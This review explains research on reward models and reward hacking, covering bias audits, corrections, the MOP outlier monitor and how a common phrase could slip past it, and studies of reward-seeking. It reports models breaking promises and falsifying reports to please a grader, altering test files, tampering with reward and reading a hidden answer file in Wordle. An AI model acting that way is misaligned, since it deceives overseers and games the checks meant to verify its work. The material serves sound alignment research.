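A relearning test measures behaviour directly. Ibarz and colleagues ran one in Atari by freezing their reward models and training new agents on them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such tests fail.

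When an agent and a reward model learn together, annotators compare clips of the agent's own behaviour, so the reward model only needs to be accurate in situations that this agent visits. A new agent trained on the same reward model starts from random behaviour and visits different situations. It also starts with a new critic, so if it fails, outdated value estimates cannot be the cause.

McKinney and colleagues first used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of feedback, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. At 8 million steps, the compared clips showed mostly good running, whereas at 1 million they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suspect that a reward model trained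 on few examples of mediocre running guides an untrained agent poorly. If so, a new agent can fail without exploiting the reward model, and a failed relearning test is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

Their second experiment came closer to reward hacking. In a small grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. Single reward networks sometimes gave squares in the outer room spuriously high rewards. Some of the policies computed from these networks did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy at least matched its original agent.

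Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes about squares they have no data on. If their errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error to about 45% (1/√5) of a single network's. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share, such as one learned from annotators who consistently favour long answers.

Testing a reward model by relearning takes a full training run, and it reveals a fault without identifying the feature responsible. It also requires a separate measure of success. McKinney and colleagues had the true reward, which chatbot developers lack. They warn that their remedies may not work in larger systems, and even in their own grid experiments, training the original agent for longer did not significantly worsen relearning.

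### Biases in current reward models

Auditors of chatbot reward models can alter text the way Michaud and colleagues altered images. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did so with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and one is a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa. At the time of the study, Skywork's Llama version ranked first on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models.

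Their length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (averaging 184 words), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. Padding should not change that rate.

A second test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A third test added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the reward model had gotten right, and counted how often the model then scored the suggested answer highest.

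| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Same, with padded correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
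| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers. It doesn't distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one of the same length, but it scores the correct one higher when that solution is padded. The four newer models are biased toward short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to the developers' efforts to remove the preference for long ones. A padded solution to a school problem is arguably a little worse than a concise one, but it should not rank below a wrong answer.

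This reversal does not show up in a plain correlation between length and score. On RewardBench2, all five models' scores correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.61), but the answers also differ in quality, and longer ones may often be better. An auditor who relied on the correlation might have added a length penalty to reward models that already undervalued long correct answers.

To reward honesty, a reward model should score a wrong answer that admits doubt above an equally wrong but confident one. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork's Llama version did so in only 0.7% of cases. The bias against hedging isn't universal, since AllenAI's model favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

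Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are sensitive to the order of options in a question and to the style of particular language models, and they describe both biases as new for reward models. When a mathematics question listed the options in a sentence, Skywork's Llama version was 24 points more accurate with the correct option first than with it last. To test for style, they measured how much more probability one language model assigned to each answer than a panel of others did, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence for the style bias is weaker than the rest because the test does not control for quality, so answers typical of that model may simply have been better.

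In all these tests, the auditor has to name the suspected bias first. Automated searches can find additional biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a search that Wang and others ran in 2026 on the Llama version of Skywork's reward model. A program rewrote answers to add a candidate feature without changing their length, and both the reward model and a strong language model scored the results. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model scored the rewritten answers higher and the language model scored them lower. These 10 features included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

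### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and its final layer turns h into a score. The researchers average h over padded answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which padding moves h. They then remove that direction from every answer:

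h′ = h − (p·h)p

Suppose h = (3, 2) and padding affects only the first number, so p = (1, 0). If the final layer computes 0.5 times the first number plus the second, the score is 3.5. The correction sets the first number to 0, which lowers the score to 2. Neither padding nor anything else the first number represents can then change the score through that number.

The correction mostly worked for length. AllenAI's model ranked padded correct answers above wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, with no loss on concise answers. DeBERTa had appeared to do well on padded answers, but its accuracy on them fell to 46.6% after the correction. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count any loss of less than five points as acceptable, which is generous, since five points also separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

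For hedging, the correction recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but it also weakened a desirable preference for confident correct answers over hedged ones. On mathematics questions that Skywork's Llama version got right, the confident answer scored higher than the hedged one 100% of the time before the correction and 60% after.

The method failed for agreement with users. On multiple-choice mathematics, AllenAI's model agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the correction (89%, up from 76%). When the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it took the user's suggestion only 28% of the time, down from 96%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreeing with a mistaken user and agreeing with a correct one lie along much the same direction, so removing one also removes the other. A separate check supports this, as a simple classifier using h distinguished padded from concise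 answers almost perfectly in the four newer models but separated the two kinds of agreement poorly in most of the five models.

The correction changes only the reward, so a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model would still contain the direction p unless developers removed it there too. Fein and colleagues did not train policies or critics on the corrected rewards, so their results do not show how much of each bias a chatbot would learn.

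### A length correction that fails under selection

Fein and colleagues ran one test of the corrected reward models that was closer to actual use, best-of-n sampling. They used each reward model to select from 64 answers per prompt generated by a small Llama model. They compared their correction with an earlier one by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend.

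By its own standard, the earlier correction succeeded. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection takes place among answers to one prompt, and there the result was different:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After the dataset-wide correction | After removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
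| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |

Three of the four newer models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The fourth already favoured shorter answers and came to favour them more.

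Correcting reward scores for length can create a bias toward shorter answers. Suppose a factual question has answers of 50 and 150 words, both scoring 1, and an essay question has answers of 450 and 550 words, both scoring 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.47 per 100 words, because the essays are longer and happen to score higher. Subtracting that trend reduces the overall correlation to zero, but it also puts the longer answer to each question 0.47 points behind the shorter one, so best-of-n sampling picks the shorter answer both times.

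The effects on quality were uneven. With AllenAI's model as the selector, the dataset-wide correction lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy with each of the other four models changed by less than a percentage point. Fein and colleagues' own method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. On everyday instructions, their method improved the length-adjusted win rate for four reward models and worsened it for AllenAI's, even though the correlation there had almost disappeared. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports the same comparison but shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' paper, so the results still lack independent confirmation.

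### Why fixed test data cannot certify a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of audit answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers quality. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the outcome also depends on the policy that developers later train.

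In a simplified version of the proof's setting, the reward is an answer's true quality plus a bonus a for each standard deviation of length. Training starts from a reference policy, with a penalty of strength τ for departing from it. If length and quality are normally distributed, removing the bonus changes the trained policy's average quality by

−aσ/τ

where σ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference policy's answers. Take a = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. If that policy's longer answers tend to be worse, with σ = −0.3, removing the bonus raises quality by 0.6 standard deviations. If its longer answers tend to be better, with σ = +0.3, the same correction lowers quality by 0.6. The audit data and the reward model are identical in both cases.

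The paper proves that auditors can tell these outcomes apart if they also examine answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, and measure features other than the corrected one. It recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. None of the 30 published corrections it surveys was reported in enough detail to meet this standard.

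In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on rewards from the Llama version of Skywork's reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on both measures, so the penalty caused these changes.

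The paper attributes the accuracy loss to training pressure moving from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging uses tokens and reward models score it lower. However, confidence rose by only four points, and pressure to be brief might make a chatbot less accurate without pushing it towards confident wording. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because four runs per setting give a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the penalised model.

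### Outliers as a warning during training

Because a policy's answers change as it learns, an audit during training can catch problems that no earlier test data would contain. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. It has a bottleneck, a compact internal code through which all information about an answer must pass before it can affect the score. Training maximises

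log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − β × (information kept about a and b)

where a is the answer that the annotator preferred and r is the score. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second charges for every detail that the code retains, at a price set by β, so a detail survives only if it predicts preferences well enough to pay for itself.

InfoRM's bottleneck should filter out weak artefacts better than strong ones. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, knowing which is longer provides only about 0.03 bits of information about their choice. At 90%, it provides 0.53 bits, so the bottleneck should be much more likely to keep it. Miao and colleagues report that chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, but they did not vary the strength of the artefact.

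The warning signal comes from the internal code. Miao and colleagues first collect answers from the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, and record the average code μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the codes spread. For a new answer with code s, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Mahalanobis distance (D) measures how far an answer's code is from the average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. Suppose the code has two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 2 units from average on the first has a D² of 4, while an answer 0.5 units from average on the second has a D² of 25. If the original codes are normally distributed, 1% of them have a D² above 9.21, so only the second answer counts as an outlier. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of current answers that exceed this threshold.

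Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive, and those answers were consistently the outliers. Developers could stop training when MOP rises sharply. They can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward to discourage outliers directly. With this penalty, an accurate critic would give lower values to partial answers heading towards an outlier.

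GPT-4 also judged the finished chatbots. On helpfulness questions, Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% against the same model trained with a standard reward model, but the standard version had no penalty for departing from the original chatbot. Against a standard version with the usual penalty, Qwen2.5-7B trained with InfoRM alone did worse on harmlessness questions, winning 29.7% and losing 37.8%. Some hacking also remained on these questions late in training. Adding the distance penalty reduced the hacking and gave the InfoRM version of Qwen a narrow lead, 33.9% to 27.1%.

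The signal depends on the bottleneck. In a standard reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so developers can't just add the test to an existing reward model. The 1% threshold is also approximate, because the researchers filter the original answers to make their codes look more normally distributed. A low MOP is weak evidence of success for chatbots trained with the distance penalty, since the penalty targets the quantity that MOP measures. GPT-4's labels are a more independent check, but they cover only the kinds of hacking listed in its instructions.

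MOP could entirely miss an artefact that was already common before training, because it examines each answer separately. A stock phrase that appears in 10% of the original answers can add at most about 9 to the D² of a typical answer containing it, which is just under the threshold in the two-number example. In principle, a policy could increase its use of the phrase from 10% to 98% of its answers without producing any outliers.

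## Measurements of value estimates and reward-seeking in trained language models

Developers who train with GRPO have no critic to inspect after they correct a reward, but the language model itself may still contain an estimate of how well its answer is going. Researchers look for these estimates with a probe, a small network trained to predict some quantity from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to decide what to write. Other researchers therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure the effect on its behaviour.

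### Value estimates without a critic

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes on models that solve mathematics problems. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and they call each position in the list a neuron. Their value probe uses one layer's list to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

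Xu and colleagues then removed the neurons to which the probe gave the least weight. The predictions hardly got worse, even with less than 1% of the neurons left. They call these remaining neurons "value neurons".

Before the model starts writing, the predictions are only modestly accurate. One measure is how often the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, where guessing would score 0.5. Across four small models and two benchmarks, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' own stated confidence and 0.62 for question length. On the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks, so some of the signal may reflect how hard a question looks. At the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

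A second probe predicts the temporal-difference error, which is the change in estimated value from one paragraph break in an answer to the next. Xu and colleagues estimated the value at each break from repeated completions, as Li, Yan and colleagues did to test critics. Xu and colleagues call the neurons that best predict this error dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The activation of one of these neurons peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve.

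Such examples look cleaner than average. Across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was only 0.28, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. The best layer's probe was still useful for choosing each next paragraph from four candidates. With it, three models averaged 72.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported temporal-difference signals in language models.

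*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic during training with a probe, a linear formula that predicts the average reward on a prompt from the policy's activations and its uncertainty about each token. The probe was about as accurate as a separate critic the size of the policy, including on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Answer length alone predicted the reward much less accurately.

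The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the activations from one supply the baseline for the other. A mistaken estimate can therefore add noise but can't favour one token over another, much like a critic's mistakes when λ is 1. When Choi and colleagues let an answer supply its own baseline, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

A policy can evidently contain usable value estimates without a critic. But in both studies a program checked the answers, so "value" here means the chance of being correct. Neither study used a reward model with an artefact. Choi and colleagues leave open whether their method works with noisier rewards, such as scores from a judge model.

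### Where the value neurons come from

Much of the signal in the value neurons predates reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a record of past rewards. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, with two models that other groups had trained from it. The original shared roughly 44% of its top 1% of value neurons with each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The signal may appear this early because noticing when an argument is going wrong helps a model predict human text.

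The neurons also carry over between tasks. A value probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.69 on easier school problems, higher than the alternatives the researchers tried. They found similarly small sets of predictive neurons for programming and for following instructions.

### Disabling the neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero and tested the model again. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

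| Benchmark | Type of task | Intact model | Value neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Disabling the same number of random neurons, or of neurons picked by a probe for the next token, had little effect. The next-token result suggests that the damage from disabling value neurons isn't a side effect of selecting neurons with a probe. However, disabling neurons that a standard pruning method ranks as important lowered performance by 27 points in one layer, so some of the value neurons may simply be important to the model in general. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and note that the value neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that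 a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show whether the model uses a value estimate. Suppose some neurons record how many unknowns a problem has. That number helps predict whether the model will succeed, but the model also needs it to solve the problem. Disabling those neurons would ruin the answer even if the model never used an estimate of its own success.

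### Predicting success and wanting it

A language model could predict whether it will succeed without trying to succeed, just as a student can realise halfway through an exam that they are going to fail and not mind. Unlike a deep Q-network, a language model has no built-in link between its value estimates and its choices. To show that it uses these estimates to pursue success, researchers would have to raise its estimate for one of two possible continuations and find that it then chose that one more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons they studied may be connected to reward-seeking, but call this a hypothesis that needs direct testing.

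Probes have a further weakness when the reward is biased. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations to predict scores from a reward model that favours a stock phrase. The activations encode which words the language model has written, so the probe can learn to predict a higher score whenever the phrase appears. It could do this even if the language model had never been trained on that reward, so accurate predictions would not show that the language model itself estimates the reward. The PRIME probes did not measure expected reward either.

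### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Behaviour can show more directly whether a model pursues reward. But if a chatbot drops a stock phrase after being told that the phrase no longer scores well, it may be seeking reward or following its developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by making the grader's preferences conflict with those of the people the model is supposed to serve. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences cause its behaviour.

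Their method has four steps:

1. They describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of news articles, memos, forum threads and other documents, about 20 million tokens per world.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the tested model on each world's documents.
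4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the gap between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of about zero, because it would write the same code in both worlds.

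Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, saw the contrast between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote code in the users' style. A model might also disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops.

Højmark and colleagues added the opposing authority after a simpler version failed. When they changed only one authority's preference, models assumed the others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

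They also chose features with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The documents describe preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The authorities include the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law that should matter little to a programming model. Each gets a matched amount of text.

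To check that the method can identify which authority a model favours, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model had. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader.

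The method assumes that language models have something like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by inferring a single numerical degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions worked well for highly capable models. This result makes "belief" a reasonable description, but it does not show that fine-tuning on millions of tokens changes only the intended belief.

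### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

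They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
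| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader in both worlds. The gap also grew in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2. The researchers prefer this scale because percentages near 0 or 100 can't change much. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore added little promise-breaking, while learning that the grader rewards honesty removed most of it. Perhaps the checkpoint's training had already led it to expect finished tasks to score well.

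Developers don't normally announce a reward correction in thousands of documents. Until a model like this notices the correction, either an outdated belief about the grader or an outdated value estimate could sustain the artefact. New information can correct a belief without the retraining needed to change a habit.

### Models already trained to hack

The method also gave higher readings for models known to reward hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to both models and to the originals. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger after this training, rising from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

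The documents never mention altering test files, so the increase suggests that the models had learned more than one exploit. Kimi's smaller increase is consistent with Redwood's impression that the training had a weaker effect on it. The documents also describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. On the promise-breaking tasks, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error.

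Comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable than any single gap. If the documents about the grader are more persuasive than those about users, every gap will be too large, but the difference between two versions should be less affected. A gap near zero is harder to interpret because models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

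*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a similar dependence on the grader in Hacker-Opus, a model trained on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, it attacked computer systems without authorisation and tampered with its reward, but it stayed aligned where there was no clear grader. This behaviour is consistent with reward-seeking, but also with a set of habits triggered by anything that resembles a training task. Giving the model opposite beliefs about the same task can help rule out the second explanation.

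### Repeating an exploit within a session

An exploit can also persist without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contained the secret word. A program recorded every time a model opened that file, so the researchers needed no judge to detect the exploit.

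Roth and colleagues, who call hacking "addictive", had five models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Two of the models never opened the file. The other three often played several games before first opening it, but after that they almost always opened it again.

Much of this pattern could arise even if one exploit had no effect on the next, because models that cheat often account for a disproportionate share of the exploits. Suppose two models play the same number of games, one cheating in 90% of them and the other in 10%, and each game is independent of the others. The overall rate is 50%, but 90% of the games with an exploit belong to the first model, so the rate in the game after an exploit is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

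Analyzing each model separately removes the differences between models, but sessions of the same model can also differ. One may list the files in its first game and see the solution, while another never looks. Games after a first exploit also come later in the session, when the model has had more time to explore and more losses to react to. Roth and colleagues did not assign the first exploit at random, so they can't separate its effect from these differences.

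The model may repeat the exploit simply because its context now records where the file is and that opening it worked, even though its weights don't change during a session. In a separate Wordle experiment, models cheated less when the file was harder to find, and finding it once removes most of that difficulty. Roth and colleagues also take the repetition as a sign that the exploits are deliberate. This is plausible for later games, although the prompt never forbade the model to read other files.

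In a randomised version, the researchers could tell every model where the file is, but start only half of the sessions with a game in which the model has already used it. Any later difference between the two halves would be due to the earlier exploit, not to knowledge of the file. To study persistence, the researchers could then fill the file with wrong answers and count the further games in which the model consults it.

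### Testing for a persisting artefact estimate

None of these experiments tracked whether a value estimate changes when the reward is corrected. Doing so would require measuring the estimate before and after the correction, and intervening on the estimate itself.

Researchers must take the first measurement while the reward model still favours the stock phrase. They could train a probe to predict the proxy reward, then apply it to pairs of partial answers that differ only in that phrase. They would need to repeat this on the model as it was before reinforcement learning, because a probe can learn to detect the phrase in either model. In the two-answer example, when half of the answers that begin with "Certainly" are honest, the estimate should rise from 1.15 before the phrase to 1.30 after it. Once the bonus is gone, the correct values for the same mix of answers are 0.70 before the phrase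 and 0.40 after it. An updated estimate would therefore fall by 0.30 at the phrase, while an outdated one would still rise by 0.15.

The second measurement is harder because further training changes the activations that the probe reads. Choi and colleagues updated their probe throughout training for this reason. But a probe retrained on the corrected scores would learn the new reward and could hide an outdated estimate in the model. Researchers would do better to keep the original probe and check that it still distinguishes good answers from bad ones when neither contains the phrase. If the model has a real critic, they can avoid the problem by showing the critic the matched texts directly, as Langosco and colleagues did with images from CoinRun. In either case, they would need several measurements during further training.

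If the estimate is still too high, the researchers can lower it inside the network just before the phrase would appear and count how often the model still writes it. As controls, they can make equally large changes in random directions and test the model's ordinary skills, since disabling the value neurons badly damaged performance in mathematics. If lowering the estimate makes the phrase rarer, the old reward is still influencing the model through that estimate. If the phrase stays just as common, the estimate is probably only a leftover prediction, and the developers will have to look elsewhere in the policy for the cause of the habit. Such interventions are feasible in large models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

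## Reports from production training

Public chatbots also pick up artefacts from their rewards, and their developers sometimes publish accounts of them. The fullest is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit to a reward for a style of writing. A single such mention does almost no harm, which makes the habit harder to remove by correcting the reward.

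### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. The company investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

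The increase with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", came with standing instructions that called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses in other styles. The instructions could explain part of this difference, and so could the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

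The evidence that the reward was at fault comes from an audit by OpenAI. Its coding agent, Codex, compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how strong the preference was, although OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high. The creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Scoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a duller word, as in the altered-input audits described earlier, would isolate the effect of the word.

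OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in training responses with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. For example, if "goblin" appeared in 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of others, tripling both would give 12% and 0.15%. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by a nearly constant factor, so one would expect this pattern if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount under every prompt.

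OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The caution is justified, because both sets of responses came from the same model, and some other change in training could have raised both rates. A control would repeat the training run without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such run.

### From the model's answers to its training data

The habit had a second way to spread, because OpenAI reused its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company describes a loop:

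1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often during training.
4. The developers fine-tune a model on answers generated this way.
5. That model produces the tic even more readily.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

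Repairing the reward does not change these examples. Developers can recalculate the rewards in a replay buffer, but supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an example regardless of how a reward model would now score it. The loop also doesn't need a critic, because the habit can pass from one model to the next as text, even if none of the first model's value estimates are kept.

Later reinforcement learning might not remove the habit, even with a perfect reward. In the earlier two-answer example, the artefact answer was much worse than the honest one, so correcting the reward made it less common. But a good answer with one goblin in it is about as good as the same answer without the goblin. If the two receive equal rewards, training doesn't favor the plain version. A penalty for departing from a reference policy doesn't help, because it keeps the two answers in the same proportions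 as in that policy. If fine-tuning has raised the share of answers with a goblin from 1% to 5%, and the fine-tuned model is then used as the reference, the best policy under the corrected reward still puts a goblin in 5% of its answers.

Developers may therefore have to clean the data or penalise a harmless tic, as well as remove the bonus. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had almost no effect in Epifano's experiment, but a word search can find nearly all of them if the list includes the right words.

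### Why GPT-5.5 is not a clean test of persistence

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. This drop is weak evidence about what the model had learned. Even with the same weights, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about 66% if the Nerdy responses had instead mentioned it at the average rate for other styles.

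GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, this is not clear evidence that the habit survived the correction of its reward. OpenAI does not specify whether the faulty reward was active during part of that training or whether the habit came only from the reused answers. Its account also has no measurements from a model trained entirely after the fixes. The case is good evidence that a model can inherit an artefact from its predecessors, and fairly good evidence that an artefact can transfer from one prompt to others. To learn what remains after a correction, researchers need a known change of reward during training, as in Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment.

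Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, tells the model not to mention the listed creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. It does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back.

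OpenAI does not mention a value function in its account or disclose whether it trained these models with a critic. Counting mentions of goblins in finished responses cannot show whether a critic played a part.

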